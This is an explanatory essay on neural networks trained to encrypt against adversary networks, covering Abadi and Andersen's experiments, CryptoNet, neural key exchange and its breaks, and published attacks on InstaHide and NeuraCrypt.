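Abadi and Andersen trained neural networks on random messages and random keys, using gradient descent to minimize a loss function, without showing them a cipher. Earlier researchers had mostly used neural networks to agree on secret keys. Abadi and Andersen instead supplied the keys and tested whether networks could learn to use them.

### Mixing and transforming

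In the main version, the plaintext and the key are each 16 random bits, represented as −1s and 1s. Alice's network joins the two into a list of 32 numbers and passes it through five layers.

The first layer is fully connected, so each of its 32 outputs is a weighted sum of all 32 inputs and can combine any plaintext bit with any key bit. The other four layers are convolutional. Each slides a small window along the list of numbers and computes the same function at every position, so the four together have only 44 weights, compared with 1,024 in the first layer. The second convolutional layer moves its window two places at a time, which shortens the list from 32 positions to 16, and the last maps every number into the range from −1 to 1. The resulting 16 decimals are the ciphertext.

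Image-processing networks usually have these layers in the opposite order, because neighbouring pixels are related. A plaintext bit has no natural neighbour among the key bits, and Abadi and Andersen wanted the networks to learn the pairing. They wrote that pairing the bits by hand would certainly have worked but would have been uninteresting.

The network needs several layers because no single weighted sum can compute XOR. Suppose m is a plaintext bit and k a key bit, each either −1 or 1. Their sum is −2 or 2 if they are the same and 0 if they differ. To compute XOR, a network must first add the two bits and then apply a function that is high at 0 and low at −2 and 2. The fully connected layer can add the bits, and the convolutional layers can form the function by combining a rising curve with a falling one. Alice's network can therefore learn a one-time pad, though its design doesn't require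 it to.

Many ciphers would work equally well. For example, Alice could shuffle the bits of the key before XORing it with the plaintext, as long as Bob shuffled his copy the same way. A 16-bit key can be shuffled in about 21 trillion ways.

Bob's network has the same structure as Alice's but its own parameters. Eve's is almost the same, but its first layer is smaller because it doesn't take the key as input.

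### Why Eve should guess at random

The simplest joint loss for Alice and Bob, Bob's error minus Eve's, is fine in theory. Blind guessing gets 8 of 16 random bits wrong on average, so Alice and Bob cannot push the best possible Eve's average error above that.

The Eve in the experiment is not the best possible one, however. It is whatever network training has produced so far, and Alice and Bob may be able to push its error well past 8. That would be a mistake. An Eve that gets all 16 bits wrong has recovered the entire message, and needs only to flip every answer to get them all right. Abadi and Andersen therefore set the target at half the bits wrong, and gave Alice and Bob this loss for an N-bit message:

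Bob's error + (N/2 − Eve's error)² / (N/2)²

The second term is a penalty that runs from 0, when Eve gets exactly half the bits wrong, to 1, when she gets all or none of them wrong. They squared the difference so that a large leak would add a lot to the penalty and a small one very little. Some tolerance is necessary because Eve is sometimes lucky even when she guesses. If she guesses 16 bits at random, the number of wrong bits typically differs from 8 by about 2, which adds an average of 0.06 to the penalty on individual messages.

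The tolerance also weakens the incentive to eliminate small leaks. When Eve gets every bit right, causing one more error reduces the penalty by roughly 0.25. Once Eve gets 6 bits wrong, the reduction per additional error is only about 0.06 at first, and it shrinks to nothing as the number of wrong bits approaches 8. Abadi and Andersen acknowledged that, for this reason, their trained networks usually let Eve recover slightly more than chance. They tried penalties that were not squared, without satisfactory results.

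### Training in turns

Alice and Bob train on one minibatch, a set of up to 4,096 random examples, and then Eve trains on two. The extra minibatch gives Eve a slight edge. More might have fitted Eve too closely to Alice and Bob's parameters at that moment. Designers often reduce the size of the training steps over time so that a network settles, but Abadi and Andersen kept it constant so that each side could keep responding to changes in the other.

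In one successful run, Bob and Eve both started with high errors. Alice and Bob began to communicate well, but in a code that Eve gradually learned too. Around step 10,000 Eve's error began to rise again, and by about step 15,000 Bob's was near zero and Eve's near 8. Most networks, by contrast, improve more or less steadily during training. Abadi and Andersen compared this back-and-forth to evolution because a change that looks random mixes the bits a little, and gradient descent then quickly increases the mixing.

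Six of the 20 initial runs with 16-bit messages failed. In each, either Bob's average error never fell below 0.05 bits per message, or Eve's never rose above 7.3 bits. Even an average of 0.05 could mean a wrong bit in one message out of 20, but ordinary error correction could fix that.

### What a fresh Eve recovers

Success against the Eve that took part in training is weak evidence of secrecy, because that Eve trained against a cipher that kept changing. Abadi and Andersen therefore froze Alice and Bob in the other 14 runs, reset Eve to random parameters, and trained it again on the finished cipher. They did this five times for each pair, for up to 250,000 steps each time.

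The fresh Eves got between 4.67 and 6.97 bits wrong, with a mean of 6.1, so all of them did clearly better than chance. Abadi and Andersen then counted a run as successful, by a standard they called "somewhat arbitrary", if Bob's error stayed at or below 0.05 and the best fresh Eve got at least 6 bits wrong. Ten of the 20 runs met this standard. With minibatches of 512 examples instead of 4,096, only a third of runs did.

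These error counts can be turned into a minimum leak. For random, independent bits, the information that the ciphertext gives about the whole message is at least the sum of what it gives about each bit. If Eve gets a bit wrong with probability p, the uncertainty that remains about that bit is at most

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

so the ciphertext has revealed at least 1 − h(p) bits about it. For a given average error, the total is smallest when the errors are spread evenly over the positions. If Eve gets e of the 16 bits wrong on average, then

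I(P;C) ≥ 16 × (1 − h(e/16))

This treats Eve's decimal guesses as whole bits, which is harmless because an output of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 has the same average error as guessing "1" with 70 per cent probability.

| Eve's wrong bits | Where the figure comes from | Penalty on Alice and Bob | Minimum leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Ideal | 0 | 0 bits |
| 7.3 | Threshold during training | 0.008 | 0.09 bits |
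| 6.97 | Highest error of a fresh Eve | 0.017 | 0.19 bits |
| 6.1 | Mean of the fresh Eves | 0.056 | 0.66 bits |
| 4.67 | Lowest error of a fresh Eve | 0.173 | 2.1 bits |

At the mean, the penalty of 0.056 is smaller than the 0.06 that luck alone would add, so a leak of more than half a bit barely affects the loss. This leakage was avoidable because every message had a fresh key of the same length, and XORing the two would have leaked nothing.

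The true leaks may also be much larger than these minimums. If a cipher sent four of the 16 bits unencrypted and hid the other 12 perfectly, an ideal Eve would get 6 bits wrong on average, so the cipher would meet the standard of success exactly while leaking 4 bits. The Eve used in training would probably have detected a leak this crude, but the example shows that average error reveals little about which parts of a message are exposed.

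Later experiments give no reason to think that the original Eves were unusually strong. In *Neural Cryptography*, a student project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Modesitt, Henry and colleagues tried to replicate the result and succeeded less often. Their networks converged only when they trained Alice and Bob together briefly before introducing Eve. They also objected to the time limit on the fresh Eves, because training Eve for longer often allowed it to recover many more bits. In one example, Eve recovered nearly 70 per cent of the plaintext, about the same as the best Eve in the original experiment. Eve gained nothing from the extra training in only about one trial in six.

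In *Neural Networks Meet Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2024), Wøien, Catak and colleagues used keys from a conventional public-key system and let the networks learn the rest. When Eve trained twice as much per batch as Alice and Bob, it recovered more than 60 per cent of the plaintext, compared with a mean of 62 per cent for the fresh Eves in 2016.

### The cipher that training found

Abadi and Andersen examined the cipher from one successful run, though not exhaustively. Changing only the key changed the ciphertext, so Alice was using the key. But the cipher was not XOR. Many ciphertext entries lay between the two bit values, and flipping one key bit caused large changes in three to six of the 16 entries and smaller changes in others. With XOR, flipping a key bit would have changed exactly one entry. The effect of each plaintext bit was spread across entries in a similar way.

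The architecture partly explains this spreading. Each output of the first layer can influence only two or three ciphertext entries, because the windows in later layers are so small. A key bit that strongly affects six entries must therefore have a substantial weight in at least two of those outputs.

Designers of conventional ciphers aim to spread the influence of each bit, but this doesn't make a cipher secure, and a one-time pad is secure without it. Modesitt and colleagues concluded from their own runs that Alice and Bob had learned "more of an obfuscation than a method of encryption". They thought the decimals were a large part of the problem, because Alice could map plaintexts to arbitrary values between −1 and 1 instead of combining bits. Decimals also take more bits to transmit, since a 16-bit message becomes sixteen ordinary 32-bit numbers, or 512 bits.

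### Encrypting without a shared key

Abadi and Andersen also tried public-key encryption, in which Bob alone holds a secret key. A fourth network, trained together with Alice and Bob, turns the secret key into a public key that Alice, Bob and Eve all receive.

Most runs failed. Alice and Bob often seemed to have learned to communicate secretly, but a new Eve could then decrypt the messages nearly as well as Bob. In one run, five new Eves failed to break the cipher, but Eve learned to decrypt it when Alice and Bob trained further.

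Abadi and Andersen thought the one success was most likely due to accidental "security by obscurity". Their networks were too simple to learn the arithmetic behind real public-key systems, such as calculating with remainders, but Abadi and Andersen could not rule out that training had found a matrix operation that was hard to invert.

A simpler reason to distrust the result is that Alice uses no randomness. An Eve with the public key and a copy of Alice's network can therefore encrypt candidate messages and look for a match. If the messages had 16 bits, as in the main experiment, there would be only 65,536 candidates, which a computer could check in a moment. A method of attack existed, and the five Eves failed because gradient descent did not lead them to it.

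### Agents that learn from rewards

In these experiments, Alice is trained by gradient descent, which works backwards from Bob's and Eve's guesses, through their networks, to the ciphertext. It can therefore calculate how a slight change in each entry of the ciphertext would affect either guess. Agents trained by reinforcement learning normally have much less information to learn from. They act, receive a reward, and become more likely to repeat actions that earned a high one.

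Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, turned the problem into a game for such agents, called covert communication. Alice must tell Bob which of two messages was chosen at random, so the plaintext is one bit. Alice and Bob both see a random key, while Eve sees only what Alice sends. The predators studied by Vanneste and colleagues had no such key.

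The non-profit Farama Foundation maintains a current version of the game. According to the foundation's *Simple Crypto*, Alice can send one of four symbols, and she and Bob earn 2 points if Bob names the right message and lose 2 if Eve does. The source code shows that the message and the key each have two possible values. A perfect solution is a one-bit one-time pad, in which Alice sends one symbol if the message and key match and another if they differ. Bob would always be right, and Eve would be right half the time.

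Lowe and colleagues compared two training methods. In both, each agent has a second network, called a critic, that predicts the reward an action will bring, and training adjusts the agent towards actions with high predicted rewards. In the older method, DDPG, an agent's critic receives only that agent's observations and actions. If Eve gets better at reading one of Alice's symbols, that symbol brings Alice less reward, but her critic has no information that could explain the change. In the new method, MADDPG, each critic receives the actions of all the agents during training. After training, the agents act without critics, using only their own observations.

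| Alice and Bob's training | Eve's training | Bob correct | Eve correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | MADDPG | 96.5% | 52.1% |
| MADDPG | DDPG | 96.8% | 44.4% |
| DDPG | MADDPG | 65.3% | 64.3% |
| DDPG | DDPG | 92.7% | 67.6% |

Alice and Bob came close to the perfect solution when they trained with MADDPG. When they trained with DDPG against an Eve trained with MADDPG, Eve did almost as well as Bob, so the key gave them almost no advantage. Lowe and colleagues stress that MADDPG worked without the special loss function, alternating turns and mix-and-transform architecture used in 2016. But their task was far easier, because the agents had to hide only one bit instead of 16.

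Eve's success rate of 44.4 per cent does not indicate better secrecy than the ideal 50. Eve may sometimes have given an answer that was neither of the two possible messages, and so was always wrong, or may have been wrong systematically, in which case reversing the answers would have made it right more than half the time. The scoring encourages systematic errors. Under the Farama Foundation's rules, Alice and Bob's average reward is twice the difference between Bob's success rate and Eve's. Abadi and Andersen avoided this simple subtraction because it rewards Alice and Bob for making Eve wholly wrong. Against a competent Eve, the highest average they can reach is 1 point. The second row of the table would give 1.05, which reflects a badly trained Eve rather than an exceptionally good cipher.

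Lowe and colleagues knew that agents in competitive games can overfit to their opponents, learning a strategy that fails when the opponent changes, so they trained a group of different policies for each agent. These groups did better than single policies in games of chasing and blocking. They did not report the same experiment for covert communication, or a test with newly trained Eves. For a one-bit message, though, a researcher can test secrecy without training an Eve, by running the trained Alice on the four combinations of message and key and counting how often each symbol goes with each message. These counts show exactly how well the best possible Eve would do.

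Two later studies show how much the results depend on how well Alice and Bob are trained relative to Eve. Many methods train agents on stored records of past rounds, whose messages may follow a code the agents have since abandoned. *Correcting Experience Replay for Multi-Agent Communication* (2020) revises the stored messages to fit the current code. Alice and Bob's rewards rose when only they trained with this correction and fell when only Eve did. *Cooperative and Competitive Biases for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained Eve with MADDPG throughout and compared several methods for Alice and Bob. Two of them did well early on, and would have looked secure had training stopped then, but they lost ground as Eve improved. The paper's own method, F2DDPG, kept its high rewards.

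Researchers still use the game as a benchmark, but mostly to measure how well agents coordinate. *Action-Graph Policies* (Gupta, Hare and colleagues, 2026) tested a new method on six tasks, including this game under the name "Crypto", and the method achieved the highest final reward on all six. The paper reports the team's total reward but no separate scores for Bob and Eve. The same total could mean that Bob is always right and Eve guesses at random, or that Bob is right 75 per cent of the time and Eve 25 per cent.

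Their method may also let Bob do well without decrypting anything, so it is unclear what the agents learned. Before each action, the method combines information from all the agents' observations and available actions into a summary for each agent. If Bob's summary draws on what Alice sees, it may include the plaintext. The benchmark would measure secrecy only if everything that passes between Alice and Bob also reached Eve.

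### Longer messages and more receivers

Abadi and Andersen admitted that 16 bits may look "suspiciously tiny" to a cryptographer. They chose this length because it made the experiments faster and easier to inspect. They found similar results for 32 and 64 bits, though training succeeded somewhat more often at 64. Abhisar, Yadav and Mishra (2024) tested messages of 4 to 1,024 bits, varied the batch sizes and the number of training steps, and reported that the networks adapted well.

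Bob's accuracy on long messages is an achievement, but secrecy is harder to judge at those lengths. If fresh Eves got 38 per cent of the bits wrong at every length, as they did on average at 16 bits, the minimum leak would grow in proportion to the message, from 0.66 bits at a length of 16 to 2.6 bits at 64 and 42 bits at 1,024.

The 2016 penalty for a leak of fixed size also shrinks toward zero as messages get longer. If Alice sends four bits unencrypted and hides the rest perfectly, Eve gets on average two more bits right than she would by guessing, whatever the length of the message. The penalty is 0.06 when the message has 16 bits, 0.004 when it has 64, and 0.000015 when it has 1,024. The four exposed bits could be the most important part of a long message, and training would give Alice almost no incentive to hide them.

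The networks also grow quickly with message length. The first layer of Alice's network has 1,024 weights for 16-bit messages and would have about 4.2 million for 1,024-bit messages. A one-time pad encrypts a 1,024-bit message with only 1,024 XOR operations.

In *Learning multi-party adversarial encryption and its application to secret sharing*, Meraouche, Dutta and colleagues trained Alice with three receivers instead of one, using 64-bit messages and keys. After about 45,000 steps, all three receivers decrypted perfectly. The researchers also replaced the single Eve with four attackers. One saw only the ciphertext, one also had the key, one tried to tell real ciphertexts from random ones, and one had to say which of two plaintexts Alice had encrypted. By the end of training, none of the four did better than chance.

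The three receivers share one key and one code, so each can read what Alice sends to the others. If Alice wants to keep a message from one of them, Meraouche and colleagues have her train again with the other two to produce a separate set of parameters. With a conventional cipher, she would only have to generate a new key and give it to those two.

The attacker that holds the key is the most puzzling of the four. It has everything the receivers have except their trained parameters, so a cipher that resists it must depend on keeping those parameters secret, contrary to Kerckhoffs's principle. Meraouche and colleagues describe the cipher as a one-time pad, in which Alice XORs each plaintext bit with one bit of a shuffled key. An attacker with the key could work out the shuffle in such a cipher from about 20 messages whose plaintexts it knew. The attacker in the experiment trained on batches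 of 256 messages for tens of thousands of steps and still guessed at random, which is easier to explain by a failure of its training than by the strength of the cipher.

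## Do learned ciphers withstand stronger attacks?

When a trained attacker fails, the cipher may be strong or the attacker may have trained badly. Researchers can tell which if they can write the learned cipher as a formula and analyse it by hand. In *Learning Perfectly Secure Cryptography to Protect Communications with Adversarial Neural Cryptography* (2018), Coutinho, de Oliveira Albuquerque and colleagues designed a network that makes this possible. When they trained it against Abadi and Andersen's kind of Eve, the network usually learned a cipher that leaks information to anyone who can XOR a few bits. It nearly always learned a one-time pad when they gave Eve an easier task.

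### A cipher that people can read

Gradient descent changes numbers slightly and measures the effect, but XOR accepts only 0 and 1. Coutinho and colleagues smoothed it out by turning bits into angles. A 0 becomes an angle of 0, and a 1 becomes π, or half a turn. Adding the angles then does the work of XOR, because two half turns make a full turn, which points the same way as no turn at all. To convert an angle a back into a number between 0 and 1, the network computes

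(1 − cos a) / 2

This gives 0 for no turn, 1 for half a turn and 0.5 for a quarter turn.

Their network, CryptoNet, turns the plaintext and key bits into angles, multiplies them by a single matrix of weights, and converts the sums back. An input bit takes part in the XOR if its weight is an odd whole number and drops out if the weight is even. Weights between whole numbers give intermediate results, so gradient descent can approach a whole number gradually. With a weight of 0.9, for example, a lone 1 comes out as 0.98. After training, the researchers rounded the weights and read off the formula. CryptoNet can represent a one-time pad, but also a huge number of insecure ciphers.

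Alice and Bob use the same CryptoNet with the same weights, so encrypting a message twice under one key has to give back the plaintext. The table shows how many training runs ended in a one-time pad:

| Eve's task during training | 4 bits | 8 bits | 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Eve | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Recover the message | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Tell which of two known messages Alice encrypted | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

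Without an Eve, Alice and Bob communicated perfectly in every case, but never securely. One 8-bit network did not use the key at all and just swapped two pairs of plaintext bits, sending the other four bits unchanged.

With an Eve that tried to recover the message, the networks did learn to use the key, but usually badly. One of them learned this 8-bit cipher, in which each ciphertext bit is a plaintext bit XORed with a mask made from the key:

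| Ciphertext bit | Plaintext bit | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| c₀ | p₀ | k₃ |
| c₁ | p₃ | k₀ |
| c₂ | p₂ | k₀ ⊕ k₃ ⊕ k₄ ⊕ k₅ ⊕ k₆ ⊕ k₇ |
| c₃ | p₁ | k₀ |
| c₄ | p₄ | k₁ |
| c₅ | p₅ | k₂ |
| c₆ | p₆ | k₂ |
| c₇ | p₇ | k₁ |

The masks k₀, k₁ and k₂ each appear twice. An eavesdropper can XOR the two ciphertext bits that share a mask, and the mask cancels out:

c₁ ⊕ c₃ = (p₃ ⊕ k₀) ⊕ (p₁ ⊕ k₀) = p₁ ⊕ p₃

This reveals whether p₁ and p₃ are equal. The other two repeated masks do the same for p₄ and p₇ and for p₅ and p₆. For ciphers of this form, the leak equals the number of message bits minus the number of independent masks. Here that is 8 − 5 = 3 bits, so the eavesdropper can narrow 256 possible messages down to 32, even though the key's eight random bits were enough to hide the whole message.

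Alice and Bob's use of the same network explains one of the three repetitions, but not the other two. This cipher swaps p₁ and p₃, and Bob's copy has to swap them back. Suppose Alice had masked the two bits differently, with x in position 1 and y in position 3. Bob's network would move the bit masked with y to position 1 and apply the mask x, which removes y only if x and y are the same. With a shared network, any swap therefore forces a repeated mask.

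The Eve used in training could not exploit any of this. As with the flip cipher, knowing that two bits matched did not help it guess either one, so it still got four of the eight bits wrong on average. Alice and Bob already had the best possible score, so training did not push them to separate the masks.

Coutinho and colleagues concluded that Eve's job was too hard. In their second set-up, Eve receives two plaintexts and one ciphertext and has to tell which plaintext Alice encrypted. Against the cipher above, this is easy. Two random messages differ in at least one of the three leaked comparisons seven times out of eight, so an Eve that checks them all would be right about 94 per cent of the time. Alice and Bob can now improve their loss by getting rid of the repeated masks, and one 8-bit network learned to send

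p₀⊕k₅, p₁⊕k₇, p₂⊕k₁, p₃⊕k₀, p₄⊕k₂, p₅⊕k₆, p₆⊕k₃, p₇⊕k₄

Each key bit appears exactly once, so this is a one-time pad with a shuffled key. It is therefore perfectly secret.

Communication also improved. At 16 bits, Bob decrypted without errors in 11 of 20 runs with the first Eve and in all 20 with the second.

### How much the stronger test proves

The experiment changed Eve's training and design as well as her task. The first Eve trained on two minibatches for every one that Alice and Bob received, and the second trained on twenty. The second Eve also had a layer that combines bits by XOR, as CryptoNet does. Extra training alone could not have fixed the cipher in the table, because even a perfect Eve would have scored no better than chance at the old task. But the results do not show how much of the rise in one-time pads, from 4 in 60 runs to 58, came from the new task and how much from the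 stronger Eve.

Coutinho and colleagues also enlarged this Eve's XOR layer until it could reliably break the kinds of ciphers that CryptoNet tends to learn. They could do this because they knew those ciphers and their weaknesses. For a larger network, whose formula nobody can read, they say that designing a strong enough adversary is a hard open problem.

The researchers named their method after the chosen-plaintext attack, but their game is weaker than the standard one because every message has a fresh key and Eve sees one ciphertext and cannot request others under the same key. A one-time pad passes this test but would fail the standard one if Alice reused a key.

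The Eve network receives the two messages as inputs and outputs only its verdict, so it does not choose the messages either, although the paper describes it that way. This makes little difference for CryptoNet, because random pairs often expose a repeated mask. It would matter for a cipher with a rare fault, such as one that mishandles only the message of sixteen zeros.

So a network can learn perfectly secure encryption, but the result is narrow because it depends on a key as long as the message, an architecture built around XOR, and an Eve designed to catch repeated masks. The evidence of secrecy is the formula the network learned, and Eve's failure to break it adds nothing. Coutinho and colleagues left open whether a network can learn to protect a long message with a short key, as everyday ciphers do, and advised against using neural networks for encryption in real systems.

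### Networks that agree on a key in public

In these experiments, the designers give Alice and Bob a shared key. Older research tried to have networks produce one. Kanter, Kinzel and Kanter (2001) proposed in *Secure exchange of information by synchronization of neural networks* that two networks could learn from each other over a public channel until their weights matched, and then use the weights as a key.

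Their networks are small. Each has three units, and each unit has its own inputs, which are all −1 or 1, and its own weights, which are whole numbers from −3 to 3. A unit outputs 1 or −1, depending on the sign of its weighted sum, and the network outputs the product of the three. The exchange is easiest to follow in a mirror-image version by Klimov, Mityagin and Shamir, in *Analysis of Neural Cryptography*:

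1. Alice and Bob each pick secret random weights.
2. In every round, both networks receive the same random input, which is public, and Alice and Bob announce their networks' outputs.
3. If the outputs differ, nothing changes.
4. If the outputs match, Alice and Bob each adjust the units whose own output equals the announced one. Every weight in those units moves one step up or down, in a direction set by the public input and output. A weight that is already at −3 or 3 cannot move past that limit.

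The weight limits bring the two networks together. Suppose Alice has a weight of 1 where Bob has −1, and both move up four times. Alice's weight goes to 2, 3, 3 and 3, while Bob's goes to 0, 1, 2 and 3. The gap closes because Alice's weight stops at the limit of 3 while Bob's keeps rising. Once two weights are equal, they stay equal as long as they make the same moves. In simulations by Kanter and colleagues, large networks took about 410 rounds on average to match completely.

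If each network had only one unit, Eve could train her own copy to the same weights, because she sees all the inputs and outputs. With three units, she can't tell which ones changed their weights. An output of 1 can mean that all three units gave 1, or that any one gave 1 and the other two gave −1. That leaves four possibilities per round, and the number of possibilities multiplies with every update.

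Kanter and colleagues tested the scheme against an eavesdropper with an identical network that followed the same learning rule as Bob. With 101 inputs per unit, the eavesdropper took about 125 times as long as Alice and Bob to reach the right weights. Even an eavesdropper that started with all but one of the right weights in each unit was likely to drift away from them. The researchers said they had no mathematical proof of security, but considered their simulations clear evidence of it.

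Klimov and colleagues explained why this imitator fails. Alice and Bob move only when their outputs match, which makes it more likely that their individual units match too. Eve has to move at the same moments, whether or not they suit her network. In a simplified version with two units, suppose that any unit matches its counterpart with probability p. When Alice and Bob move, the chance that they move a given unit together is

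p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

For Eve and Alice it is only p. If p is 0.8, it is 94 per cent for Alice and Bob but 80 per cent for Eve and Alice. At about that level of similarity, Eve's mistakes begin to undo her progress, so she never gets much closer to Alice.

Having explained why the imitator fails, they broke the scheme with three attackers that were not imitators. All three only listen.

Eve doesn't know the outputs of Alice's units, so in the genetic attack she tries every combination that fits the announced result. She starts with one network. Whenever Alice and Bob update their weights, she replaces each of her networks with four variants, one for each possible combination. Once she has about 2,500 networks, she stops adding variants and deletes the networks whose outputs disagree with Alice's. In more than half of the tests, at least one remaining network matched Alice's weights before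 Bob's did.

The geometric attack corrects a single network's errors. When Eve's output differs from Alice's, probably just one of Eve's three units is wrong. It is most likely the one whose weighted sum is closest to zero, because a small difference in weights is enough to change its sign. Eve flips that unit's output before updating her weights. In more than 90 per cent of trials with 100 random starting points, at least one of Eve's networks synchronised with Alice's before Bob's did.

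In the probabilistic attack, Eve keeps a list of probabilities for the seven values each weight could have, rather than guessing the weight. After every announcement, she works out how likely each unit is to have moved and updates the lists. By the time Alice and Bob finish, nearly all the probability is usually on the correct weights.

In their original test, Kanter and colleagues trained only one kind of eavesdropper, which tried to do what Bob did without Bob's advantages. The successful attackers all took other approaches, so the test was a poor guide to what other eavesdroppers could do.

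The scheme's defenders could respond by allowing a wider range of weights. The imitator needed 58 rounds when weights ran from −1 to 1, but around ten million when they ran from −4 to 4. Mislovaty, Klein and colleagues (2004), a team that included Kanter and Kinzel themselves, report in *Security of neural cryptography* that the protocol withstood the attacks by Klimov and colleagues, but that a new attack by a large group of cooperating eavesdroppers revealed the key. Coutinho and colleagues reviewed encryption and hashing algorithms that other researchers had built with chaotic neural networks, and report that cryptanalysts broke all of them.

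### Encodings that a stranger can learn from

A hospital may want an outside company to train a model on its scans without seeing them. Ordinary encryption would hide the scans but make them useless for training. Two methods were meant to disguise images while still letting a neural network learn from them. People designed the rules for both, so neither is strictly a learned cipher, but both relied on the hope that data that look scrambled to a person are safe.

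*InstaHide*, published in 2020, blends each private image with another private image and several public ones in random proportions, then randomly flips the signs of the pixel values. Its designers released a public challenge with 5,000 encodings made from 100 private images. Each encoding combined two private images and four public ones.

Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, recovered recognizable copies of all 100. Their attack had three stages:

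1. They dropped the signs. A pixel value of 0.4 may appear as 0.4 or −0.4, but its absolute value is 0.4 either way, so the random flips gave no protection.
2. They trained a network to tell whether two encodings shared a private image. It was right 91 per cent of the time, which was enough to sort the encodings into 100 groups. A second network compared each encoding with four members of a group and was right 96 per cent of the time.
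3. They solved for the images. Each private image appeared in about 100 encodings, always mixed with different companions. The labels, which *InstaHide* blends in the same way, gave away the proportions. That left a large system of equations, which gradient descent solved approximately.

Adding more images to each blend helped the attackers, although the designers had expected it to make the blend harder to undo. With more images, the combined public images looked more like random noise, which averages out. Carlini and colleagues also built an attack for images that are encoded only once, which requires the full set of public images. For blends of four images, it identified all three public ones 69 per cent of the time, and subtracting them left the private image. Separately, they recovered the exact originals from the challenge by attacking the random number generator in the *InstaHide*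 software.

Luo, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Fusion-Denoising Attack on InstaHide with Data Augmentation*, showed that altering the images before blending them easily defeated the attack by Carlini and colleagues. They then presented a new attack that broke InstaHide even with this change.

Carlini and colleagues also proved that no encoding of this type can be fully secure. Their proof assumes that a learner can use encoded data to train a model that is at least slightly better than guessing. Given two datasets whose labels follow opposite rules, the learner must produce different models, so an attacker can tell the encodings apart by training a model too. If one dataset is changed into the other one example at a time, at least one of those changes must make a detectable difference. For a dataset of n examples, the attacker's advantage is at least on the order of 1/n, which is small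 but not negligible in the cryptographic sense. The proof does not rule out secure ciphers for Alice and Bob, because only Bob, who has the key, needs to get anything out of their ciphertexts.

#### From a slight advantage to a complete break

*NeuraCrypt* (2021) uses a neural network with random weights as its secret key. It cuts an image into patches, passes each patch through the network, adds a secret number pattern that depends on the patch's position, and shuffles the encoded patches. The shuffle changes with every image, but the network and the position patterns stay the same for the whole dataset.

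NeuraCrypt's designers published two challenges. In the first, the attacker has the original images and their encodings and must match them. Carlini, Garg and colleagues (*NeuraCrypt is not private*, 2021) matched all 14,643 images correctly in under six hours on one machine.

Because the method is public, they could generate as many random encoders as they liked and train networks to judge whether an encoded patch came from a given original patch. The networks were right 80 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Combining the patches of a whole image raised the accuracy above 95 per cent. With 10,000 candidates, that still produces hundreds of false matches for each image, so the first attempt paired only a few per cent of the images correctly.

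Those few were enough to continue. Patches from the same position resemble each other because they share a secret pattern. This similarity let the attackers undo most of the shuffling. They then compared originals and encodings position by position across the entire dataset. The correct pairs gave consistent results, while the wrong ones added only random noise. Better alignment helped them find more correct pairs, which they used to train a copy of the secret network. About 60 correct pairs contain enough data to determine the network's 30 million parameters. With the copy, they could encode any image and look for its match.

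The designers replied that, in the situation they had in mind, a hospital would publish only the encodings, and that an attacker who already had the originals would have no reason to attack. They had already conceded in their paper that *NeuraCrypt* cannot withstand an attacker with matching pairs of originals and encodings. Their second challenge, in which the attacker lacks the originals, remained unsolved, and Carlini and colleagues agreed that their attack did not work there. But they objected that a scheme can pass the second challenge and still be completely insecure, and that a hospital cannot take back a published dataset if somebody finds a better attack ten years later.

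Carlini and colleagues have the stronger argument where communicating agents are concerned. An eavesdropper can often guess or even choose some of the agents' messages, so a cipher that reuses its key has to withstand an Eve who has many known pairs of plaintext and ciphertext. The attack also shows why cryptographers reject a cipher at the first sign of weakness. Abadi and Andersen's newly trained Eves recovered about 62 per cent of the bits, which their standard for success allowed. Abadi and Andersen used a new key for every message, which prevents the kind of accumulation that broke *NeuraCrypt*, but if Alice and Bob reused keys, an advantage of that size could be the first step towards a complete break.

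### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

Fluri and colleagues have shown that language models can break conventional ciphers, but searches of the preprint server arXiv found no attack from 2025 or 2026, by language models or by people, on a learned cipher with a key. The lack of attacks is weak evidence of security, because cryptanalysts have little reason to attack a cipher that nobody relies on.

The closest recent attack targets encoders without a key. In *semantic communication*, a network compresses an image or sentence into a short signal that preserves its meaning. *Towards Secure Semantic Communications in the Presence of Intelligent Eavesdroppers* (2025) describes an eavesdropper who has a copy of the encoder, for example because its makers released it. She encodes a candidate image and uses gradient descent to adjust it until its signal matches the intercepted one, so she doesn't need to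 train a decoder. This attack is another reason to assume, as Kerckhoffs did, that the method is public.

Running encryption on decimal numbers creates another weakness. *Deep Neural Cryptography*, a 2025 talk by Shamir, Gerault and colleagues, examined a neural network that computes AES, the standard cipher for protecting data. The network was built by hand, not trained, and gives the right answer for every input made of bits. A natural way to compute XOR in such a network is to take the distance between the message bit and the key bit, which is 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ. But an attacker who can choose the input may submit 0.1 and then −0.1 in place of a message bit. If the key bit is 0, the distance is 0.1 both times. If the key bit is 1, the distances are 0.9 and 1.1. This difference carries through to the ciphertext and exposes the key bit. When inputs were restricted to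 the range from 0 to 1, a related attack still recovered the whole 128-bit key every time.

They also found a remedy and proved that it works. It adds layers that force the output to zero for any input too far from a whole bit. A purely passive Eve could not carry out these attacks. However, CryptoNet and Abadi and Andersen's Alice also accept decimal inputs, and both experiments used only whole bits.

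New neural encryption schemes continue to appear, but their tests remain modest. *Dense auto-hetero associative memories applied to noisy communication channels* (2026) combines a memory network with a pseudorandom mask and tests it against two trained attackers that try to sort ciphertexts into ten message classes. Both attackers are nearly perfect when they have the mask's key, but without it their accuracy stays at the 10 per cent expected from guessing, however much data they collect. The secrecy in this test therefore comes from the mask, a conventional component, and the memory network hides almost nothing by itself.

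Kaaki, Slim and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage-Aware Encrypted Semantic Communication with Key-Conditioned Signal Perturbation*, trained a system to send English sentences under a shared key. In good channel conditions, Eve's reconstructions scored about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how many words and word pairs match the original. But Eve's text decoder had two layers, while Bob's had four, and unlike Abadi and Andersen in 2016, the researchers did not retrain it against the finished system. They acknowledge that a stronger or retrained attacker might do better.

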